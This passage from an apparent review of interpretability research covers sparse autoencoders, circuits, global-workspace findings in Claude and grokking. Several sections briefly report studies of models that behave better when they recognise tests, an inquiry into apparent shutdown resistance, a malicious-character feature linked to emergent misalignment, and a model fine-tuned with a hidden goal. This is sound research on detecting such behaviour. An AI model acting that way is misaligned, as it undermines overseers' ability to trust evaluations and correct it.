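Other tasks did not depend on the workspace. When researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as the model read a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest workspace directions at each token reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification.

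The result on verbal reports is partly built into the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The results on reasoning are more informative, and Gurnee and colleagues say they found them surprising. They also tested a new prediction, that if a model reasons with representations of what it might say, changing what it would say should also change how it behaves. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new representations from the workspace largely undid the improvement.

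However, the workspace doesn't account for everything it should. When the same swap was used for several questions about a country, month, animal or number, it succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked especially poorly for number words. The lens also represents only concepts that fit in one token, and it produces little interpretable output in the first third of the network.

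The comparison with the brain is looser than the title suggests. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer has no clearly separate processes competing for the workspace and none of the feedback loops that the theory attributes to the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the paper changed partly in response to questions from two of the theory's developers before publication. Anthropic invited that commentary, so it is closer to peer review than to replication. In Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside writer reproduced a small example on an open model and concluded that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

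### The assistant as a character

OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment found a feature for a malicious character. Studies of released Claude models have looked at how fine-tuning gives a model its usual character, the helpful assistant. During the fine-tuning of Sonnet 4.5, a feature for mystical and often harmful AI characters became less active on the honeypots, and so did one for attempts to make a model play a misaligned AI. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had really improved, apart from any change in how well it recognized tests.

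Gurnee and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with its pre-trained base model. In the fine-tuned model, the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared in the workspace while the model was still reading the user's message. When the model played another character, the workspace marked its answers as fictional. When the researchers made the model begin an answer against its preferences, the word "but" appeared.

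These observations suggest that fine-tuning changes how a model processes a conversation as well as how it replies. But single words are easy to overinterpret, and one experiment is evidence against treating the workspace as the assistant's private thoughts. Removing the workspace's strongest directions made the model use flatter, more mechanical language both when it described its own experience and when it described someone else opening an unexpected letter.

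### Access, replication and deadlines

| Work | Aim | Setting | Release deadline | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 audit | To check whether test results were reliable | Anthropic | The model's launch | A response to rising mentions of tests |
| Shutdown inquiry | To explain apparent shutdown resistance | Google DeepMind, with models already in use | None mentioned | A response to Palisade's results |
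| Verse planning | To trace how a model computes its answers | Anthropic, with a released model | None mentioned | The result contradicted expectations |
| Natural language autoencoders | To make activations readable for audits | Anthropic | Only for the cases from pre-release audits | They designed the tool, but the audits raised unplanned questions |
| Global workspace | To find what a model can report and reason with | Anthropic, with released models | None mentioned | They planned the search but not all the results |

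Some of this work required access to the newest models. Researchers can't learn whether noticing a test changes a model's behaviour by studying a model that doesn't notice tests. Gurnee and colleagues also found that larger models were generally better at holding a concept in mind while copying unrelated text, so a study of only small models would have underestimated this ability.

Outsiders can't repeat most of the experiments on the same models. They can't find out, for example, whether other steering strengths would have changed the 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5. In several of these studies, Anthropic's own models also graded the results. The shutdown inquiry is much easier to check because it used only prompts, written reasoning and models that the public could use. Others soon tested the same explanation on more models and found its limits. In an international agenda for safety research,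 Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) treat models' recognition of tests as a serious problem and call for secure access for independent investigators.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit is the best example here of research under a deadline. It identified an effect, ruled out one simple explanation and left the mechanism for later work. Researchers continued to study the effect after the model was released. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a way to measure unspoken recognition of tests, and Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the workspace during tests. Removing those representations could again expose misbehaviour. Neither team has yet worked out the circuit that connects recognising a test with behaving well.

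## Whether the findings survive controls and simple baselines

Several of the findings about large models depend on one tool, the sparse autoencoder. OpenAI used it to find the malicious-character feature involved in emergent misalignment, and Anthropic used it to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers adopted the tool to undo superposition, though Cammarata now doubts that superposition is what makes neurons hard to interpret. Researchers can check the tool's results without settling that question, and since early 2025 several groups have compared it with simpler methods and tried it on untrained networks.

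### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list z, in which most numbers are zero, and the decoder uses z to rebuild the activations:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x′ = Dz + c

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are adjustable offsets. Each column of D is a direction of length one, and the matching number in z is the strength of that feature. Training reduces the following loss, averaged over many activations:

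loss = |x − x′|² + λ × (sum of the numbers in z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and using fewer features.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations from the first two directions at strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone at strength 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first and 5 in the second. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also introduces a small bias, because the loss is lowest when the third feature has a strength of 4.95 instead of 5. Some newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features rather than penalising their strength.

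Real dictionaries are far larger. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features to describe the 2,304 activations in one layer of a small model. Training doesn't specify what each feature should mean. Afterward, a language model usually labels each feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

### The claims of 2023 and 2024

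Autoencoders first found features in small transformers, including features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. By the end of 2024, as Korznikov and colleagues recount, researchers had scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and several open models. They claimed that the features were easier to interpret than neurons and that people could use them to steer a model.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists three studies that successfully used the features: one removed a bias from a classifier, one found undesirable features in a model of people's preferences, and one stopped a model from writing a certain kind of code. Each study examined a single example, and they differed in how carefully they compared the autoencoder with alternatives.

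Most research on autoencoders measured how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving this trade-off between accuracy and the number of features, but later concluded that it had learned far more from trying autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, which proved mostly false. Attempts to use autoencoders to make models forget particular knowledge also went poorly. The team then cut back its work on autoencoders, though it still considered them useful for discovery.

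### Detecting concepts with little or bad data

Kantamneni and Engels, then at MIT, ran the most thorough of these tests, with DeepMind's Neel Nanda as senior author. They collected 113 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. For each, they trained probes on activations at the last token of the text in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. One set of probes used only the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the two answers. The other set used the original activations and five standard methods, from logistic regression to a small neural network.

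The researchers expected the autoencoder to help most when data was poor, because a probe that starts from meaningful features should need fewer examples. They therefore cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, mislabeled up to half of the examples, or changed the style or language of the test questions.

Their comparison imitated what a practitioner would do. When the training data resembled the test data, they picked the best method for each task on one set of examples and scored it on another, with and without the autoencoder among the options. With plenty of clean data, they chose the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average score. Including it did not improve the average when data was scarce or one answer was rare. With wrong labels or changed test questions, they compared the autoencoder directly with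 logistic regression, and it generally did worse.

Kantamneni and colleagues also worked out why Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoders. Those researchers had taken each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text and compared it with the same measure for individual neurons, which is a weak baseline because single neurons may not correspond to anything in particular. Autoencoder probes that used only the last token beat a last-token baseline probe 2.2% of the time, while those that used the whole text beat it 19.6% of the time. The second figure fell to 8.7% when the competing probes could also learn which tokens to attend to, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from giving only the autoencoder probes access to the whole text.

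### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering as well as detection, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. The concepts came from the published labels of autoencoder features, so each was supposed to have a corresponding feature. For most of the other methods, they used a language model to help produce 144 labelled examples per concept.

They measured detection by the probability that a method gives a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it. For steering, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

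3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2. A zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a method can't score well by making the model just repeat "bridge".

| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning an adapter (LoRA) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
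| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows suggest two different problems. In detection, using labelled examples to choose the feature removed most of the gap, so the published labels caused most of it. Kantamneni and colleagues found an extreme case, a feature that identified places in Italy almost perfectly but was labelled as being about researchers' names. But choosing features better did not improve steering. Subtracting one average from another, which takes seconds, did better than the features on both tasks.

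The word-counting method uses nothing from inside the model, but its detection score was within three points of the best. Many of the concepts therefore have telltale words, so a high detection score, for any method, does not show that the method found something the model had computed.

### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether autoencoders would look just as successful on networks that had learned nothing. The same check had earlier discredited some saliency maps. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies they replaced all the weights with random numbers of a similar size, and in others they replaced everything except the learned tables that convert tokens to and from activations. They also used models saved before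 training began. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random numbers for every token, so the activations had no connection to the words.

They then had a language model explain 100 features from each autoencoder. To test each explanation, they had the language model use it to judge whether marked tokens in a passage activated the feature. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

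The features could still be real. Words are already sparse, since any one word is absent from most texts, and a random network may pass that pattern along. An autoencoder that finds a feature for the word "river" in a random network has described the network correctly, but the score doesn't show that the network had learned anything.

Heap and colleagues did find one measure that distinguished trained networks from random ones. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has zero entropy, and one equally active on eight tokens has three bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, where we would expect more abstract features, but stayed low in random models. Autoencoders therefore seem to pick up something that training adds, but the standard scores don't measure it.

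### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the model unchanged and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In their most successful version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. Its explanations scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder, and it scored 0.69 on detecting concepts with single features, compared with 0.72. It also did as well as the ordinary autoencoder at editing facts, such as changing the country the model gives for Paris to Japan without changing the language it gives.

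The comparison is less damaging than these figures suggest. "Close" meant a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. A direction at that limit combines 0.8 of the random direction with 0.6 of a learned one at right angles to it, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions could not move at all, the autoencoder explained only 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary one, and its score for editing facts fell from over 0.7 to about 0.6. It still matched an ordinary autoencoder at detecting concepts with single features, but with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

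The more worrying result came from synthetic data, where the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%.

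These two figures are compatible because, under the frequencies used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times any feature is active. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct most of the activations while missing almost all of the features. This matters for safety audits, which often look for rare behaviour.

The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones, so the exact percentages may not hold for real features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of the whole approach.

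### The case for discovery

Defenders of autoencoders reply that these tests mostly measure the wrong thing. Someone who already knows the concept can collect examples and train a probe, but an autoencoder is for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

There is some evidence that autoencoders help researchers find things they have no labelled examples of. DeepMind's team used them to discover that a model represents whether it knows facts about the person or place in a question. OpenAI's researchers found a feature for a malicious character without a labelled set of such characters. In another exercise, researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal used autoencoders to help find it. DeepMind's team praised that work but pointed out that the training data contained some obviously suspicious documents, which made the search easier than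 it would be in practice.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found problems in two datasets. One feature seemed to conflict with the labels in a well-known set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and many of the conflicting labels looked wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they rejected about 25% of the labels. Another feature was good at identifying ChatGPT's text in a second dataset, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

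The researchers later found that ordinary logistic regression could also reveal both problems. This weakens the case for autoencoders less than it seems to, because by then they knew what to look for. The autoencoder also comes with labels that people can browse, while a probe gives a single direction that someone still has to interpret.

The grammar feature beat logistic regression by a wide margin on the sentences with wrong answers. But both methods were about equally accurate on the whole collection, so the feature must have done worse on the sentences with right answers. To show that autoencoders are better for discovery, researchers would have to give one group autoencoders and another group a good alternative, then count what each group finds before anyone knows the answer.

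### A partial recovery in 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited steering. They suspected that AxBench had used bad labels, so they made new ones from the tags, such as "baseball", that people attach to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others, and kept the 50 best matches. They also discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and chose a separate steering strength for each remaining feature.

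On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as the fine-tuned adapters in AxBench, though prompting was still better. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their published labels and scored close to the original low result, so the improvement came from the choice of features and labels, not from a difference in the test.

However, AxBench had sampled concepts at random, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. Their result shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, but it says little about the average feature. They also reused the adapters' score from AxBench instead of training adapters for the new labels. Prompting did better with the new labels than with the old ones, probably because the new labels were simpler, so adapters might have improved too.

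Their findings about causes may matter more. Steering got only slightly worse when they stopped checking whether features affected the output. Features chosen only because they were active on a topic tended to push the model towards that topic, though the selection method didn't guarantee this. That result supports the idea that some of the feature directions are part of how the model works. But an autoencoder may not be necessary to find such directions, since Shone and Dunlap got similar results from single neurons.

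The sparse autoencoder has a mixed record on the four tests of it as a scientific instrument. Researchers can sometimes use its features to predict what steering will do, and they have applied it to many models, but two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. Barez and colleagues list this instability as a failure mode. The usual evidence for the features has also done poorly against controls. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders very widely, well before most of these checks were done.

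### From two dozen heads to half a dozen channels

Features describe what a network represents, while circuits are meant to explain how it uses those features. The best-known circuit in a language model performs a small task in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, traced how the model does this. Roughly, some attention heads detect that "Tom" has appeared twice, others keep later heads from attending to the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name.

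Researchers test such a story by *ablation*, replacing a component's activation with something uninformative. Ablating the circuit shows whether it is necessary, as with the necessity score, and ablating everything else shows whether it is sufficient. A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the model's behaviour by itself.

The result depends on what replaces the activation. Researchers often use its average, but they have to choose which texts to average over. Suppose a neuron outside the circuit signals that a name should come next. Its activation is 5 on every "Anna and Tom" prompt and averages 0.1 on ordinary text. If researchers average over the task's prompts, the activation stays at 5, and the circuit still receives the signal from a neuron that is supposed to be switched off. If they average over ordinary text, the activation drops to 0.1 and the circuit no longer receives that signal.

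*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, compares this circuit with newer ones. The 2022 circuit had more than 1,500 channels, spread over more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and left out the MLP blocks. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers published circuits for tasks of roughly similar complexity that needed only about half a dozen channels and neurons. The researchers also used the harder kind of ablation, which averages over all the model's training text.

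The researchers found the smaller circuits in new models, not in GPT-2. They trained these models with most weights required to be zero, so each part could connect to only a few others. This showed that a network can do similar tasks in a way that people can follow, but it did not explain how an existing model did a task, as the 2022 work had. GPT-2 may spread a computation over many heads because nothing in its training discouraged that, and a model forced to use few connections may have found a quite different method.

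The essay says that this makes the comparison harder, but that the technique might be extended to existing models. One proposal is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and tie their activations together on a narrow range of text. Until someone does this and tests it, the sparse circuits are evidence only about sparse models. Such models could still be valuable if they reveal patterns that researchers can look for in other models.

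The essay also acknowledges that even in the sparse models, neurons picked at random are much harder to understand than those in the published circuits. It adds that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests interpretability researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker tests. They have little reason to adopt a stricter test, because they would have to work harder for a result that looks no better than earlier results.

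### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found brain activity that matched the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, applied to 1,000 places in the brain, should produce about 50 false alarms.

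Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that their own field has the same problem in a deeper form. To demonstrate this, they gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. The network had learned nothing about films, but its activations still depended on the words in the sentence, and AxBench shows how much can be predicted from words alone.

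They recommend stating a null hypothesis, which describes what researchers would see if the network had learned nothing relevant. The simplest way to test against one is to repeat the analysis on the same network with random weights. Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on the trained network and between 60% and 72% of the time on 19 random versions, averaging 66%. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%, of ranking first among the 20. The result therefore just meets the usual standard for statistical significance, but training adds only 14 percentage points, less than half the 30 suggested by a comparison with guessing at 50%. When Méloux and colleagues applied a test of this kind to probes, some findings disappeared and others became much smaller.

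They consider this a very low bar, because a better null hypothesis would not cure what they see as the underlying problem. A statistical model is *identifiable* if different explanations always predict different observations:

if θ ≠ θ′, then P(θ) ≠ P(θ′)

where θ and θ′ are two possible explanations and P gives the probability of each observation. If two explanations predict the same observations, no amount of data of that kind can decide between them.

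In the earlier autoencoder example, the activations alone don't determine which features are active. The pair (3, 4) could mean that two features are active at strengths 3 and 4, or that one is active at strength 5. The penalty gives the single feature a lower loss, but this doesn't establish which features the model uses. More data can help if it shows how features vary, but mathematicians have proved that the original features can be recovered only under certain conditions.

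Circuits have a similar problem when a network has several ways to do the same thing. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right name. Ablating one changes nothing because the other takes over, so neither appears necessary. But each appears sufficient when the other is ablated. One researcher could publish a faithful circuit that includes the first head, and another could publish an equally faithful circuit that includes the second. In the GPT-2 circuit, some heads did take over when researchers ablated the heads that normally copied the name. Méloux and colleagues cite exhaustive searches of toy networks that found several incompatible explanations for one behaviour.

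If many explanations fit equally well, small changes in the data, the method or the random seed can determine which one a researcher finds. This would account for much of the instability in the field. Explanations that match on the original data may also differ on new inputs. The more candidates a researcher considers, the greater the chance that a false one fits.

The argument is persuasive about the problem, but it doesn't make every explanation arbitrary. In the example of the two heads, ablating both at once would reveal the backup, and an explanation that included both would be better than either circuit. More varied experiments can rule out many explanations, though more than one may remain. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report how uncertain they are and to judge an explanation by how well it predicts the effects of new interventions. They have not yet shown that their proposal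 works for a large model.

### What a failed test means

The groups that tested autoencoders mostly worked at universities and mentioned no release deadlines. They planned their comparisons, though Kantamneni and colleagues had expected the opposite of what they found. The groups tested whether autoencoders were useful for detecting a concept, or could steer a model better than a prompt does. These practical demands improved the science here by exposing weaknesses that years of work on reconstruction had not. A wrong feature label is easy to miss when the goal is only to rebuild activations, but anyone who tries to use the feature will soon notice the error.

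But a true finding can also fail a practical test. In AxBench, linear probes were among the best methods at detecting concepts and among the worst at steering, where they scored 0.098 out of 2. A researcher who judged them only by steering would have discarded directions that reliably carried information about the concepts. Prompting won easily at steering because developers train models to follow instructions, so its success isn't evidence of how a model represents a concept. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of the model's true features might improve probes only slightly.

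In one of their own failures, they trained a probe to recognise mentions of a living room, and a single feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English text. Its score dropped to 0.64 when they translated the test sentences into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 languages and found that the feature was most active in English and not active at all in French. The practical test had shown that the label was wrong and helped them find a better one, since the feature did represent the English phrase, though not the room itself.

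## Comparison with research that had no safety aim

Many people study neural networks because they are curious about them or want to make them more capable. If they have learned as much as safety researchers, or more, the safety aim may have added little. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews much of this other work and argues that it is growing into a theory of how networks learn, which the paper calls *learning mechanics*. It compares learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

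Their paper argues for theory, so it isn't a neutral survey, and safety is one of their reasons for wanting a theory. They also admit that developers still train networks with methods found largely through trial and error.

### Networks simple enough to solve

Theorists often start with networks simple enough to analyse exactly, such as deep linear networks. Each neuron in these networks only adds up its weighted inputs, without a further step such as setting negative totals to zero. Training these networks is still complicated because the weights in different layers multiply one another.

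The smallest example has two weights in a row, whose product a should reach a target s. If the weights start equal and small, a grows at a rate proportional to

a × (s − a)

Growth is slow while a is small, then fast, then slow again near the target. A network with several independent patterns to learn follows this curve once for each pattern. If a starts at 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 takes about a third as long to get halfway to its target as a pattern of strength 1. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions first. The example shows that a network can improve suddenly after a long delay without any sudden change in how it learns.

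Other theorists study what happens as a network becomes infinitely wide. They found two kinds of training, depending on how strongly the network's output is scaled down. In "lazy" training the weights hardly move, but many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In "rich" training the weights move much further and the network learns new features. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the output was multiplied by 0.1, the weights lined up with those of the three neurons. When it was multiplied by 30, the weights barely moved, although the error still fell. A network can therefore get better at a task without learning features that an interpretability researcher could find.

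Many theorists believe that real networks behave like rough approximations of infinite ones, but nobody has proved this or even stated it precisely.

### Scaling laws

A language model's loss on new text measures how badly it predicts that text. Within a family of similar designs, the loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters, data or computation. When the other two are plentiful, a simple form of the law for the number of parameters N is

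loss = A / Nᵅ

where A and α are constants fitted to measurements. Suppose that α is 0.1 and that a model with a million parameters has a loss of 4. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by about 0.79, so the loss is 3.18 at 10 million parameters and 2.52 at 100 million. A researcher who had trained only these three models could predict a loss of 1.59 at 10 billion. Halving the loss would take 1,024 times as many parameters.

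Joel Hestness and colleagues reported scaling laws in 2017, and Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known version in 2020. The laws are commercially useful because they help a company decide how to divide its budget between larger models and more data. But Kaplan later co-founded Anthropic, so some of the researchers may have cared about safety.

Scaling laws do very well on prediction and uptake. They do less well across models. The same kind of curve recurs, but the exponent α can change with the data and perhaps with the model's design and training method, and no theory can reliably calculate α in advance for realistic models. Simplified models that can't learn new features, which serve as controls, also produce scaling laws, so the curve alone doesn't show what is special about deep networks. As with the formulas for reward over-optimisation, researchers found a curve that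 fitted before they could explain it. One proposed explanation is superposition, an idea that safety researchers helped to develop.

### Finding training settings on a small model

Developers also have to choose a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The best rate usually changes with the size of the network, and trying many rates on a large network takes a lot of compute.

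Simple arithmetic shows why width matters. Suppose that a neuron has n inputs, each equal to 1, and that one training step raises every weight by the learning rate η. The neuron's total then rises by η × n. With η = 0.001, it rises by 0.1 if there are 100 inputs and by 10 if there are 10,000. Many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large one in an adversarial example for the same reason. Dividing the learning rate by the width solves the problem in this example:

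η = η₀ / n

With η₀ = 0.1, the total rises by 0.1 at either width. The full method, the *maximal update parametrisation*, uses different rules for different parts of the network and adjusts the starting weights. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived it by asking which rules would let an infinitely wide network keep learning features without its activations growing without limit.

Yang and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on transformers of several widths. The best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under the usual rules, but stayed nearly the same under the new rules. Developers could therefore find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

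This finding does well on all four tests. The theory predicted which settings would work in larger models, the usual rules provided a baseline, and other researchers have extended the approach from width to depth. The theory also explains more than a scaling law does, because the rule came from an analysis of training. The main gap is that it describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

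Neither finding would help someone tell whether a model has a backdoor. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics alone is too low-level to answer questions about meaning.

### Delayed learning and its accidental discovery

Research on *grokking* began without a stated safety aim and later attracted safety researchers. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of arithmetic. Many of the tables used arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock with 97 hours. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so before training it had no information that 5 comes after 4.

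In one run, the network trained on half of a division table. It was nearly perfect on that half within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to become nearly perfect on the other half. It showed very little sign of learning the general rule before step 100,000, by which time most people would have stopped training.

The claim that this discovery was accidental comes from later accounts. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) reports that Alethea Power told a conference in September 2022 that a teammate had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop the training. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards accidentally left experiments running for days instead of hours. They wanted to know how many sums a model had to see before it could add any two numbers. The accounts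 are compatible, though their details differ, and Power's is first-hand. In Yaqub's classification, this was a Mertonian discovery because the researchers reached their goal by a route they hadn't expected.

Other researchers soon found grokking outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) showed how to produce it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and how to remove it from arithmetic tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in models that aren't neural networks, including linear regression. Properties peculiar to neural networks therefore can't be the only explanation for delayed learning.

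### How a network adds modulo 113

Power and colleagues had noticed that some of their trained networks arranged the numbers in a circle, but did not work out how the networks used this arrangement. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked this out for a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They were partly motivated by safety, since they worried that larger models might suddenly develop harmful behaviour such as reward hacking. They worked independently or at Berkeley, and Nanda credits mentoring from Anthropic's interpretability team with making the investigation possible.

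The network turns each number a into an angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It stores the cosine and sine of that angle, does the same for b, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c with another identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

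If c is right, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. The angle is then a whole number of turns, so its cosine is 1, the highest possible value. If c is wrong, the cosine is lower, sometimes only slightly. The network therefore repeats the calculation with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and adds up the results. The right answer gets the highest score for every k, while the wrong answers that come close vary with k.

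For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 modulo 113. The table gives the scores of four possible answers, with all five cosines weighted equally for simplicity.

| Possible answer c | Score with k = 14 only | Sum of all five cosines |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 2.6 |

With one cosine, 45 is almost tied with the right answer. With five, no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

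Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network's calculations. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network's predictions much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the error by 70%. Replacing the scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines also lowered the network's loss on unseen sums.

They then used the explanation to study training. The *restricted loss* measures how well the network does with only the five frequencies, and the *excluded loss* measures how well it does on its training examples without them. The network mostly memorised its examples for the first 1,400 passes through the training data. The general method then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, while performance on unseen sums hardly changed. That performance improved suddenly only in the next phase, as the network lost what it had memorised.

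This is good evidence that a sudden change in behaviour can follow a gradual change inside a network. However, Nanda and colleagues could define the measures only after studying the fully trained network, and they couldn't use them to predict when the change would come.

According to a later account, memorising requires larger weights with each extra example, whereas a general rule needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. Training that favours small weights should then lead to the rule once there is enough data. Barez and colleagues report that this account predicted two effects that researchers later confirmed. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned the rule loses it after further training on too little data. In "semi-grokking", a network improves late but only partly.

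The role of that preference for small weights is less clear. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or a similar constraint, but Power and colleagues' most dramatic run had no penalty on large weights. Random variation between training steps may have had a similar effect in that run.

### Clocks, pizzas and a common method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks often add in another way. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the clock, because it adds angles. In the alternative, the pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle. The average lies on a line through the centre that reveals the sum, but it moves closer to the centre as the two points get further apart. The score therefore has an extra factor:

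|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The factor is 1 when a and b are equal, 0.71 when they are a quarter turn apart, and 0 when they are on opposite sides of the circle. When the factor is 0, that circle gives the network no information about the answer, so the network needs other circles. One network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three.

A network learned the pizza method when Zhong and colleagues fixed its attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally. In that network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores for each circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. A network with ordinary attention used the clock. Nanda and colleagues' explanation was therefore probably right about their network but didn't hold for all similar ones. According to Quanta Magazine, only about 40% of the methods the MIT researchers found were versions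 of the clock or pizza, and the researchers couldn't decipher the rest.

The pizza explanation was also incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had checked what the network's MLP block computed by trying every input, but hadn't explained how the block computed it. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the clock formula explained 81% of the variation in artificial scores made with the pizza formula, and the pizza formula did equally well on clock scores. A good fit, which is the usual evidence, therefore doesn't identify the method unless researchers also test the alternative.

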